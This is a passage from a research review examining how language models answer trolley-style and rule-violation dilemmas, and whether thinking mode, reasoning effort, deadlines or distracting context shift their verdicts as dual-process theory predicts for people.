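Most models still reject pushing the man in the footbridge case. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models, nearly all with openly available weights. All ten pulled the lever in the trolley case in over 90% of runs. In the footbridge case, nine chose inaction in more than half of the runs, even when the prompt gave them a ranked list of rules that put minimising human harm first. Models chose inaction even more often when saving five people meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or killing a healthy patient for organs. Singh and colleagues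 counted refusals as inaction, which makes little difference for the nine models that refused fewer than 2.6% of prompts but matters for OpenAI's reasoning-trained gpt-oss-20b, which refused 19%.

Singh and colleagues also report that nine models' uninstructed answers fitted a ranking with "avoid direct personal harm" at the top better than a utilitarian ranking. This finding is weaker than it looks, because they also say that scores on different rankings are not comparable. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model without reasoning training. Samway and colleagues had found that this model saved the larger group only slightly more often than chance, so its fit with the utilitarian ranking may reflect weak resistance to causing harm more than careful counting of lives.

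Large commercial models disagree about the footbridge case. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both firmly refused to push the stranger, on the grounds that a person should not be used as a means to an end. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Google's Gemini was the only model to endorse the push. With thinking off, the five models Madur tested reached the same majority verdict in 79 of 100 scenarios, and the other 21 included variants of the footbridge case.

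Madur also asked each model to name the ethical framework behind its answer. Gemini 3 Flash chose "utilitarian" about 59% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose it for only 30% to 34% of its answers and chose "deontological" for 41% to 45%, the highest share of the five models. These labels are a model's description of its own answer and may not reflect how the model reached that answer. But they provide no evidence that OpenAI's newer reasoning-trained models have continued the shift toward utilitarian answers that Pfeffer and colleagues described.

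Models differ most on Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday ethical dilemmas by Benedict Brady. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to get round the rules to enrol a minor in a cancer study. *Same prompt, different morals*, The Decoder's May 2026 report on the results, describes recent Claude models as the most rule-bound. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle, and Claude differed most from the other models on honesty. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly avoided moral language and relied on what the user wanted. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behaviour most when instructed to follow a deontological or consequentialist outlook.

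These scores need some caution. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies by majority vote, so models from three of the four companies were judging themselves and their rivals. More importantly, the benchmark measures how a model responds to a user's request. A model that often refuses will look deontological, and one that always complies will look consequentialist, whether or not it has weighed any consequences. The Decoder describes Grok as carrying out ethically charged requests with little moral reflection, which seems closer to obedience than to utilitarian reasoning.

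Even so, the spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning ability alone makes models utilitarian. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 are both strong reasoners, but they landed at opposite ends of the scale. Their developers' choices about values are a more plausible cause. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, for example, asks for standards of honesty substantially higher than those in ordinary human ethics. A model that reasons well can apply a learned rule as easily as it can add up lives. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* reports a similar result across trolley problems and other dilemmas, with reasoning models tending towards consequentialist or rule-based choices and models without reasoning staying closer to human intuitions.

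Reasoning training could still make every model somewhat more inclined to save the greater number than its developer's other training alone would. Differences between companies can't rule out this weaker claim, and the results for o3-mini and o3 on the described footbridge case are what we would expect if it were true. But o3's 88% rejection of the same act under a different question suggests that any such effect is weak enough for a change of wording to reverse it.

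## What changes when thinking is switched on in the same model?

Switching thinking on changes few of a model's moral verdicts across a broad mix of questions. Madur found that it changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Most other comparisons from 2025 and 2026 also show modest effects, but one model's choices moved by 68 percentage points on one set of dilemmas.

### Why keep the model fixed

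The gap between GPT-4o and o3 that Himmelreich found on the footbridge case could come from o3's reasoning or from anything else OpenAI changed between the two models. Switching thinking on and off in one model rules out most of the other explanations, because the weights stay the same.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 runs and o1 in only 16. When the researchers switched on thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cooperation fell only from 100 to 96.

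Claude may respond less to reasoning than OpenAI's models do, so this contrast doesn't prove that o1's training caused the larger drop. In a related game, GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when Li and Shirado had it reason through fifteen steps. But GPT-4o had planned the steps in advance, and in one trial the last step included ensuring self-interest, which largely determines the answer. Thinking mode, by contrast, doesn't prescribe what the model reasons about.

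Comparing the same model with thinking on and off does not perfectly isolate the effect of deliberation. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when thinking is off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the software inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go. The model answers directly after it because its developers trained it to. The developers trained the largest models on a mixture of replies with and without reasoning. If the two kinds of reply differed in caution or tone, the verdicts might differ for that reason too. The switch can also change how a model reads a question. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), thinking led 30 of 40 open models to read "some", "or" or both more literally.

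### A hundred scenarios, with and without thinking

Madur wrote 100 scenarios. Fifteen are trolley problems and similar cases, 25 concern values such as fairness, loyalty and sanctity, and 10 concern current issues such as predictive policing. Another 20 are ten cases worded two ways each, and the last 30 are ten cases written three times each, with different people in each version.

Each of the five models answered every scenario three times without thinking, or with as little as its developer allowed, and three times with light thinking. The model's verdict was the majority of the three replies. With each reply, the model also chose the ethical framework behind it from a list of six. Only 37 of the 3,000 calls failed to return a usable reply, so non-answers can't have affected the results much.

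The table gives the share of scenarios in which the majority verdict or label changed, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Average reasoning length, in tokens | Verdict changed | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% (0–3) | 9% (4–15) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% (2–11) | 11% (5–18) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% (0–3) | 10% (4–16) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 912 | 8% (3–14) | 19% (12–27) |
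| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% (4–15) | 15% (8–22) |

Some of these verdicts would have changed even if the setting had not. Within a single setting, a model's three replies gave conflicting verdicts on between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios. If a model's verdict on a scenario were a coin toss, its three replies would conflict 75% of the time, and the majority verdicts from two sets of three replies would differ 50% of the time. So chance produces at most about two changed verdicts for every three scenarios with conflicting replies, or fewer than five even for the least consistent model. The eight changes in DeepSeek and nine in Qwen are therefore probably not all due to chance, but the single changes in Claude and Gemini may be.

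The rationale labels are noisier than the verdicts. Within a setting, they varied on 4 to 22 scenarios, which by roughly the same arithmetic could produce up to 15 changes by chance. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the rationale label more often than the verdict. That matches the counts, but a label with six options will change more often than a verdict with two even if thinking has no effect. Running each model twice with thinking off would have shown how many changes to expect by chance.

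A changed verdict may also reflect only a small change in the model's probabilities. Madur ran DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. At that setting, a drop in the probability of "permissible" from 51% to 49% would reverse the verdict.

Thinking did not shift the labels in a consistent direction across models. DeepSeek labeled 43% of its answers utilitarian without thinking and 48% with it, while its deontological share went from 46% to 47%. GPT-5.5 used both labels slightly more often and the other four labels less often overall, and the remaining models hardly changed. None of these shifts was statistically significant. DeepSeek changed its label in 19 scenarios, but its utilitarian share rose by only about five points, so most of the changes must have cancelled out.

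The verdict counts don't indicate whether thinking made the models more or less utilitarian, because "permissible" is the utilitarian answer to some scenarios and not to others. Gemini's verdicts do bear on Greene's prediction. With thinking off, it was the only model that endorsed pushing the stranger. Its only changed verdict was in another trolley problem, so it must have endorsed the push with thinking on too.

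Thinking had mixed effects on consistency. Madur varied the people in ten cases and counted how many cases got different verdicts as a result. With thinking on, the number fell from three to one in DeepSeek and from two to one in GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one in the others. But some of the variations are morally relevant, so different verdicts don't always show bias. Without thinking, for example, DeepSeek allowed an unemployed parent with hungry children to steal food but not a middle-class professional who was simply not paying. On the ten cases with two wordings, Claude and DeepSeek were each fully consistent without thinking and inconsistent on one case with it.

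The comparison has other limits. Claude's thinking ran to a sentence or two and Qwen's to several pages, so the differences between models partly reflect how much each one wrote. Gemini's baseline included minimal reasoning, which may have hidden part of any effect. Madur wrote the scenarios without having a panel of ethicists check them. Many were drawn from famous cases that were almost certainly in the models' training data, and thinking is unlikely to change an answer that a model has memorised, such as the usual answer to the switch case.

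### Does thinking narrow disagreement?

Across all 100 scenarios, the five models agreed with one another about as much with thinking as without it. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.79 with thinking and 0.78 without it.

Madur then looked separately at the 21 scenarios on which at least one model had disagreed with the rest when thinking was off. These include the footbridge and loop cases, inheritance tax and consensual cannibalism. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, an average of 5.4 agreed with thinking off and 6.7 with thinking on. Agreement rose in ten scenarios, fell in four and stayed the same in seven.

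Madur's choice of scenarios makes this rise hard to interpret. Five models form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree when the models are unanimous, six agree when one model differs from the rest, and four agree when the models split three to two. Every disputed scenario therefore had to start with six or four agreeing pairs, and because four is the minimum, only scenarios that started at six could fall.

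For example, suppose that on some borderline scenarios each of five models independently answers "permissible" with probability 0.8, whether thinking is on or off. On average, 6.8 of the ten pairs of models will agree. All five models will agree the first time in about a third of these scenarios, which the experimenter sets aside. The average among the rest is 5.2. When the models answer those remaining scenarios again, the average rises to 6.8, even though thinking has no effect. This is called regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one next time, because chance helped make the first result extreme.

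The real models gave steadier verdicts than these invented ones, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole rise. A fairer comparison includes the 79 scenarios on which all the models had agreed. Agreement on those could only fall, and it fell on four, with one model newly disagreeing in each. Across both groups, average agreement rises from about 9.0 pairs to about 9.1, so most of the gain seen on the disputed scenarios alone disappears.

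Selecting the scenarios that were in dispute with thinking on, rather than off, would reverse the finding. Madur's counts imply that there were 18 or 19 such scenarios. On those, a little over six pairs agreed without thinking and a little over five agreed with it, so thinking would appear to create disagreement.

Madur calls the effect directional and modest. The test on the 21 scenarios gave *p* = 0.026, which would not be significant after correcting for the twenty or so comparisons in the paper. Alpha on this set rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.36. None of these figures corrects for how the scenarios were selected. To do that, an experimenter could use one run without thinking to pick the disputed scenarios and a second such run as the baseline.

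### Other comparisons within a model

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the trolley problem, using 27 scenarios from a collection called Absurd Trolley Problems. With thinking on, Qwen 3 pulled the lever in 66% of cases instead of 59%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate also rose by seven points. Ding and colleagues count pulling the lever as utilitarian, but in some scenarios it sacrifices only the player's savings or the *Mona Lisa*. If the percentages refer to the plain versions of the scenarios, and not to the versions that told models to follow a particular philosophy, seven points is a difference of just two scenarios.

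Samway and colleagues found small rises in the two Qwen 3 models they ran both with and without thinking. These results are consistent with the same effect, but they are also weak evidence.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models weigh age, status, numbers and other factors in self-driving-car dilemmas as people do. Across 75 model configurations, those with reasoning matched human preferences more closely, mainly among small models. The fitted equation implies that a reasoning model with one billion parameters is about 30% less distant from human preferences than a non-reasoning model of the same size, but only about 9% less distant at 100 billion. Takemoto ran some models with thinking both on and off, but the analysis pools them with models that always reason, so the estimate mixes the effect of the switch with differences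 between models.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested seven models with thinking on and off on cases where two patients need the same kidney. One patient has a habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. With thinking on, five of the seven models rated that patient as more responsible. The increase was more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale in Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed little or moved slightly the other way.

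Thinking had less effect on the choice of who should get the kidney. With or without it, the models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random, whereas about two thirds of people in an earlier study gave the kidney to the patient without the habit. Thinking brought most models' ratings of responsibility closer to human ones but, if anything, made random choices more common. Greene's theory makes no clear prediction here, because one patient gets the kidney whatever the model decides, so the number of lives saved is the same.

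*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports the largest effects. It examines "subject-first" choices, which put protecting one party ahead of the wider consequences. Each model answered 285 prompts four times at each setting, and only the thinking effort varied. The paper's measure of these choices fell by 27 points in GPT-5.6 Sol from no thinking to maximum thinking, and by 68 points in MiniMax M3 from disabled to adaptive thinking. It fell by about 30 and 33 points in two other models and changed little in Claude Sonnet.

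This is the direction Greene's theory would predict, although protecting someone is not the same as refusing to harm them. The effect did not grow steadily with effort. MiniMax made slightly more subject-first choices at its low setting than with thinking disabled, and GPT-5.6 Sol made more at its second-highest setting than at the one below. The content of the reasoning also mattered, because subject-first choices became more likely when the researchers inserted reasoning that prioritized protection.

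The choice of questions probably explains much of why Madur found so few changed verdicts. The 285 prompts concentrate on a single kind of conflict, whereas all five of Madur's models gave the same answer to 79 of the 100 scenarios before any thinking. By subtraction, about 21 of the 25 verdicts that changed in Madur's experiment were on the scenarios where the models had initially disagreed. That is roughly one in five verdicts on those scenarios, compared with one in a hundred on the rest. Madur also used light thinking, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from none to the maximum. Claude Sonnet was stable in both experiments, but in Madur's it wrote only 33 tokens of reasoning on average, which is very little deliberation to test.

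## Do models told to hurry or to reflect respond as people do?

Only some models do. In the closest replication so far of a human time-pressure experiment, two of eight language models changed their verdicts as hurried people do. The deadline had no effect on two others, and the remaining four matched part of the human pattern or reversed part of it. The models judged whether someone had broken a rule, and almost nobody has run the same test with sacrificial dilemmas.

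*Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) reports the original experiment on people. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) adapts it for models.

### When the text and the purpose of a rule diverge

Suppose Mary bans shoes in her apartment to keep the floor clean. A guest in dirty boots violates both the text of the rule and its purpose, and a barefoot guest with clean feet violates neither. A guest in brand-new shoes violates only the text, and a barefoot guest with very dirty feet violates only the purpose. The last two cases resemble conflict dilemmas because judging by the text and judging by the purpose lead to different answers.

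Flanagan and colleagues tested 359 people on eight rules of this kind, including bans on dogs, on sleeping on benches and on smartphones in class. Participants read each story one sentence at a time, then said whether the person had violated the rule. One group had to answer within 4 seconds, while the other had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The table gives the share of answers in which the rule was judged to have been violated.

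| What the person broke | Within 4 seconds | After 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | 94% | 96% |
| Text only | 52% | 67% |
| Purpose only | 43% | 26% |
| Neither | 7% | 6% |

People with more time sided with the text more often when it conflicted with the purpose, but time made no difference when the two agreed. Dual-process theorists look for this pattern, in which the shift appears only in conflict cases.

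The weight of the text can be measured as the average rise in violation verdicts when someone breaks the wording and the purpose stays fixed. It is ((94 − 43) + (52 − 7)) / 2 = 48 points under time pressure and about 66 after the delay. The weight of the purpose, calculated the same way, falls from 39 points under time pressure to 24 after the delay.

These shifts are several times larger than the pooled effect in sacrificial dilemmas, but the extra time may not account for all of them. The delayed group also saw the whole story again and had to explain their answers in writing, and people who have to justify a verdict may find a rule's text easier to cite than its purpose. When Flanagan and colleagues used the same procedure with 1,204 new participants, people again gave the text more weight after the delay. They gave the purpose less weight, but this change fell just short of significance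 (*p* = 0.068).

This result runs against the expectation that reflection favours outcomes. Quick answers depended more on whether the floor got dirty, and slow answers depended more on what the rule said. This doesn't refute Greene, because his theory concerns an aversion to harming people, and a guest in new shoes harms nobody. One can also think that a guest broke the rule but did nothing wrong. Still, the result fits Kahane's doubt that slow thinking consistently favours one kind of moral judgment.

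The quick answers seem to involve moral judgment, not just a guess at what the rule-maker wanted. In another experiment, Flanagan and colleagues gave 127 students rules with either decent or wicked purposes. In one wicked case, a king imposed a speed limit to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. On a seven-point scale, students' agreement that a person had violated the rule rose by 2 points when the person acted against a decent purpose, but by only 0.35 points, which was not significant, when the purpose was wicked.

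### A deadline that does not bind the model

Nunes and colleagues gave the same stories to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, with about 240 runs for each model. After each story, one version of the prompt added "Remember: you will only have 4 seconds to answer", and the other told the model that it must reflect for 15 seconds first. The researchers accepted only a one-token answer and dropped the request for a written explanation, because it could have led the models to reason in text. Any difference between answers to the two versions could therefore come only from the meaning of the reminder.

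The reminder had no significant effect on GPT-4o or Llama, although both responded strongly to the text and purpose of the rules. It did affect Gemini and Claude. The table compares their violation verdicts with people's, listing the hurried condition before the delayed one.

| What the person broke | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 52% → 67% | 54% → 70% | 89% → 98% |
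| Purpose only | 43% → 26% | 46% → 49% | 18% → 24% |

In the text-only cases, Gemini's figures are within three points of the human ones, and Claude moved in the same direction. In the purpose-only cases, people became much less likely to find a violation after a delay, whereas Gemini hardly changed and Claude became slightly more likely to find one.

GPT-4o's lack of response is weaker evidence than Llama's because of the temperature settings. Nunes and colleagues chose a temperature for each model that brought the spread of its answers as close as possible to the spread among people, which meant 1.8 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for Claude. Temperature divides the scores from which a model's probabilities are calculated, so the same change in those scores shifts the log-odds 4.5 times as much at 0.4 as at 1.8. A change that would move Claude from 50% to 68% would move GPT-4o from 50% to only 54%.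 Llama and Gemini ran at nearly the same temperature (1.0 and 0.9), so the difference between those two is easier to trust.

A coding mistake also reversed part of the original design. The hurried people had judged eight cases each and the delayed people four, but these numbers were swapped for the models. Nunes and colleagues don't think this mattered much, but the conditions differed in the number of cases as well as the reminder.

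### Newer models and reworded prompts

The second experiment used four newer and mostly smaller models, and this time all four reacted to the reminder. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, giving the text more weight and the purpose less after the supposed delay. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave the purpose more weight after the supposed delay, the opposite of what people did.

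Nunes and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the question, and swapped the numbers that stood for "yes" and "no". With four system prompts and two numberings, they obtained about 10,000 valid answers from each model. They repeated the analysis on six subsets, one for each system prompt and one for each numbering. The text and purpose of the rule had significant effects in every subset, but the effects of the reminder were less consistent. In Claude Haiku, it significantly shifted the weight of the text in four of the six subsets, and in Qwen it had a significant effect in only two.

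The researchers conclude that sensitivity to time pressure is much more brittle than sensitivity to the rule itself. It is certainly smaller, but counting significant results exaggerates how brittle it is. The shift in Claude Haiku's use of the text had *F* = 14.4 in the full data. Because *F* grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers, the same shift would give about 3.6 in a quarter of the data, just below the 3.84 needed for significance. A small but constant effect could easily lose significance in two of the six subsets. A better check would compare the size of the shift across system prompts.

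The computation was also less tightly controlled than in the first experiment. Two of the system prompts did not tell the model to reply with only a number, and when Nunes and colleagues used the same prompts in a companion experiment, the replies came in several formats. A model that writes a few words before its number does extra computation, and the reminder could influence those words. GPT-5 Mini may also have done some reasoning, since it ran with reasoning set to "minimal".

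Nunes and colleagues note that the human pattern was clearest in the smaller models and suggest comparing different sizes within one family. That comparison is needed because the two groups of models also differ in age and training. Within the newer group alone, reliance on a rule's purpose shifted in the same direction as in people for two models and in the opposite direction for two others.

### Changing the reasoning effort

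A third experiment removed all mention of time and changed how much the models could reason. It ran GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b 60 times each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with eight cases in every run.

Effort had no detectable effect on the verdicts of GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 or Gemini. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b was more inclined to find violations than at medium or high effort, by an amount that depended on the type of case. In Claude Sonnet 5, the weight of the text declined as effort rose:

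| | Weight of the text |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium effort | 0.764 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0.691 |
| People, 4-second limit | 0.476 |
| People, 15-second delay | 0.657 |

With more effort, Sonnet moved slightly away from the letter of the rule, whereas people moved towards it with more time. Sonnet's result (*p* = 0.027) may be due to chance. Each model's analysis included four terms that could show an effect of effort, which makes 20 tests across the five models, and about one of them should fall below *p* = 0.05 by chance. The strongest result for gpt-oss-120b (*p* < 0.001) would remain significant after correction for 20 tests.

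The amount of extra reasoning is also unclear. In a small follow-up, Nunes and colleagues saved the models' reasoning and found that Sonnet had written some in only 3 of 24 responses at high effort. Sonnet itself determines when to reason, and a question about shoes may not trigger it. If Sonnet also answered directly most of the time in the main experiment, its results are weak evidence about deliberation. The reasoning the models did write tended to focus on the text of the rule, even when the person had violated only its purpose, so it does not obviously explain why Sonnet's judgments moved away from the text.

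Nunes and colleagues interpret the mostly flat results as a sign of fluency. A person who understands what a rule is can usually tell whether someone has broken it without reasoning step by step, and the models seem able to do so too. They also point out that a delay may affect people only by letting them suppress a first, moralistic reaction. If so, more time beyond that would not make people more literal either, and comparing low with high reasoning effort would miss the effect of suppressing that reaction. Switching reasoning off entirely would match the 4-second limit more closely.

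### Competence or imitation

Nunes and colleagues argue that a competent model should ignore the deadline. Time pressure changes people's answers because it deprives them of resources they need to apply a rule properly, but describing a deadline to a model doesn't deprive it of any. The model can either predict what a hurried person would say or answer as someone with enough time would. On this argument, GPT-4o and Llama answered like someone with enough time, which showed a better grasp of rules than imitating a hurried person would.

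The rival explanation is that models reproduce what they have read about people. Flanagan and colleagues published their results in April 2023, before the training cutoffs of all four models in the first experiment, so the study could have been in their training data. Simple memorisation would predict the human pattern in all four, but the reminder had no effect on two of them, and Claude 3 moved the wrong way when only the purpose was broken. Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation fits the results for Claude Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash better.

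Stronger evidence against memorisation comes from an experiment without time pressure. The researchers wrote new versions of four of the rules and tested models whose training data ended before the new stories existed. In one original story, a man brings a naughty monkey into a restaurant that bans dogs, and in the new one a woman brings a squawking parrot. The models' verdicts still depended on both text and purpose. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new stories, which the researchers had not expected, and all four models did the same.

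This is good evidence that the models can apply rules to cases they haven't seen, though the new cases are similar to the old ones, differing for example in whether the animal is a parrot or a monkey. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models fail as stand-ins for people in scenarios that go too far beyond their training data. Closely matched stories cannot test that claim. Skill with rules also doesn't show why a model reacts to a deadline. A model could apply a rule competently and still have learned from thousands of accounts of haste and deliberation that people who take their time read rules more literally, without remembering any particular study.

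Another weakness of the argument from competence is that the prompts asked for a human point of view. One of the system prompts in the second experiment read "You are a participant in a study about rule violation." Taking this literally would mean answering as a person with four seconds would. A change in response to the reminder could then show that the model was following its instructions, and no change could mean that it failed to play the role. To separate role-play from the model's own judgment, an experimenter could give two groups of models the same reminder, but ask one group how a hurried participant would answer and the other for their own verdict.

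If models imitate human responses, they may exaggerate them. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) turned five well-known illusions about time, such as emotional events seeming longer, into short stories. People who read the stories showed the expected illusion in 7 of 10 conditions. The 14 models reproduced every effect that people showed, generally more strongly.

Sacrificial dilemmas would be a good place to look for such exaggeration, since real deadlines change people's verdicts so little. If mentioning a deadline changed a model's one-token verdicts much more, the model would probably be imitating a common idea of hurried people rather than their actual behaviour.

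### Asking for a gut feeling

Very few published studies have asked a model for its gut feeling about pushing the stranger and then for its considered view, while holding the amount of written reasoning constant, though the experiment is easy to run.

Even tests based on timed human tasks tend to remove the time limit. *ABHBench* (2026) measures models' moral choices in the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, where about 70% of the morally relevant decisions have a countdown. The benchmark pauses the game until the model replies, because most current models cannot answer within the few seconds allowed. The paper cites research showing that human players of this game were more likely to make the morally sound choice under time pressure. In other virtual environments, people in a hurry helped strangers less often. There is no equivalent finding for models yet.

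Researchers could test models with the design of the human experiments that Kara-Yakoubian describes. In these, one group had to think about reasons for their answers and another had to rely on their intuitions. One of the experiments added a third group, who had to think about their intuitions. This third instruction is useful because it requires as much thought as the first, but about intuitions instead of reasons. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms, so a model that became more utilitarian under the same instruction would match Greene's prediction but differ from these participants.

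Outside moral judgment, *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) compared normal and urgent versions of science and maths questions and found that nearly all models wrote fewer tokens when the prompt conveyed urgency. Telling a model to hurry in a free-text experiment on sacrificial dilemmas would therefore mix the effect of the instruction's meaning with the effect of shorter reasoning. Running the experiment once with one-token answers and once with free text would separate the two.

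The wording of the deadline also matters. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated under a time limit. They closed the most deals when every turn included a reminder to act with urgency, fewer when it gave the number of seconds left, and the fewest when it included neither. GPT-4o and Llama didn't respond to the numerical reminder that Nunes and colleagues used, "4 seconds", but they might have responded to a plain instruction to hurry. The result therefore doesn't establish that time pressure in general has no effect on them.

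Asking for a quick answer may also be a poor way to imitate intuition. Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, collected people's intuitive and deliberate answers to questions about what follows from a statement, and tried to reproduce the whole spread of answers, including the mistakes. A weighted mixture of prompts that gave the model different personalities did this better than a plain prompt for the answer. People's gut reactions vary much more than the replies a single model tends to give when it answers the same prompt a hundred times. Nunes and colleagues also found that their models' answers varied less than people's, even after they had adjusted the temperature.

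*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) records "System 1" and "System 2" decisions for 100 everyday dilemmas. Human annotators made the first decision after reading only the dilemma, and the second after also reading the consequences of each option. Because the two decisions differ in the information available, a model's agreement with the "System 1" answers would not mean that it judges intuitively.

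An instruction to reflect can affect models when they are able to write out their reflections before choosing. Reblitz-Richardson had two models do this, asking them to think about what was at stake before acting. Their choices moved closer to what they had judged to be right, and the shift was larger than after an equally long task with no moral content. The 15-second reminder gave models no chance to write out their reflections.

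## Do distraction and emotional context act on models as load and feeling act on people?

Distracting or emotional material in a prompt can change a language model's moral verdicts, sometimes by a lot, but not in the way cognitive load is expected to change people's. If load impairs reflection and spares intuition, people under load should endorse fewer sacrifices in conflict dilemmas and judge other cases as before. In models, irrelevant stories changed verdicts on easy cases most, and pictures made the models both less sensitive to numbers and less resistant to using someone as a means.

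### Giving a model something to remember

The most literal way to imitate load is to add a second task. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, had five small open models retain a three-word sequence while solving a problem. Accuracy on maths problems hardly changed (88.3% without the words, 88.5% with them), but accuracy on analogies fell from 45.0% to 38.5%. Counting keywords as a second task cut maths accuracy to 82.2%. Mixing the sentences of the maths problem with those of other problems lowered accuracy much more, from 89.5% to 55.1%. The memory task may have had less effect than the mixed-up prompt because the model could look back at the words.

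*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) adapts a memory test in which people check sums while remembering words. Neither study used moral dilemmas. The evidence on moral verdicts comes instead from tests that used irrelevant stories, pictures and emotional wording as interference.

### An unpleasant story before an easy choice

Psychologists have reported that pleasant smells make people more helpful and that lawnmower noise makes them less helpful. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested models for a similar effect by putting a short story before a moral question. In one story, you are waiting for a friend at a train station when a drunk man who smells of urine and sweat grabs your sleeve. The prompt then continues with "Later" and an unrelated situation in which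 the model must choose between two actions. The study used ten unpleasant stories, ten pleasant ones and ten neutral ones, such as one about brushing out a stiff hairdo after a party.

The situations included 687 easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 hard ones, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. The models answered with a single letter. The table gives the average probability that a model follows a moral rule, such as "do not kill", when the other action would break it.

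| | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases, Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Easy cases, Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Easy cases, Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Easy cases, GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Hard cases, Llama 3.2 3B | 56.1% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| Hard cases, Qwen3 4B | 63.9% | 66.9% | 61.4% |
| Hard cases, Gemma 3 4B | 63.8% | 65.3% | 62.9% |
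| Hard cases, GPT-4.1 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

Unpleasant stories lowered the score in all four models, though only slightly in GPT-4.1, the one large model. On easy cases, neutral stories lowered Llama's score about two thirds as much as unpleasant ones did, so most of that drop did not come from the mood of the story.

A dual-process signature would be a change in the hard cases and little or none in the easy ones. Llama and Qwen showed the reverse, and a simple model of noise fits their results. Suppose an unpleasant story makes a model ignore the situation in a share *e* of cases. It then scores 50% on those, even if it always answers "A", because Shaw and colleagues tested both orders of the options. This gives

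score with story = (1 − *e*) × score without story + *e* × 50%.

Llama's fall on the easy cases implies that *e* is about 64%, which predicts a score of 52.2% on the hard cases, and the actual score was 51.2%. For Qwen, *e* is about 25%, which predicts 60.4%, and the actual score was 61.4%. For each model, the same amount of noise therefore accounts for the scores on both easy and hard cases, although noise can't explain why neutral stories slightly raised Qwen's scores.

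The hard cases are an imperfect test because following one rule often means breaking another, so opposite changes can cancel out in the average. Stories of every mood made Qwen less likely to keep promises but more likely to follow the rules against causing pain or taking away someone's freedom. Shaw and colleagues also scored rule-following, not the number of lives saved, so their results can't directly show whether utilitarian verdicts became less common.

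Unpleasant stories also did not act consistently like a bad mood. They made Qwen more likely to call everyday acts wrong (33.1% instead of 11.9%). But when Qwen judged long posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the stories cut the share of verdicts blaming only the poster from 48.5% to 12.4%. Neutral stories also cut it, to 22.1%.

### Dilemmas in pictures

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, varied the number of lives at stake, which allows a closer comparison with load. They gave six models the same dilemmas as plain text, as a caption the model had written for a picture, and as the picture itself. For the trolley problem, the picture shows pixel-art characters in the style of a video game, with the text of the dilemma printed in the image. The picture adds a great deal of visual detail,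 but it is not really a distraction, since it contains the dilemma. The models could answer only yes or no.

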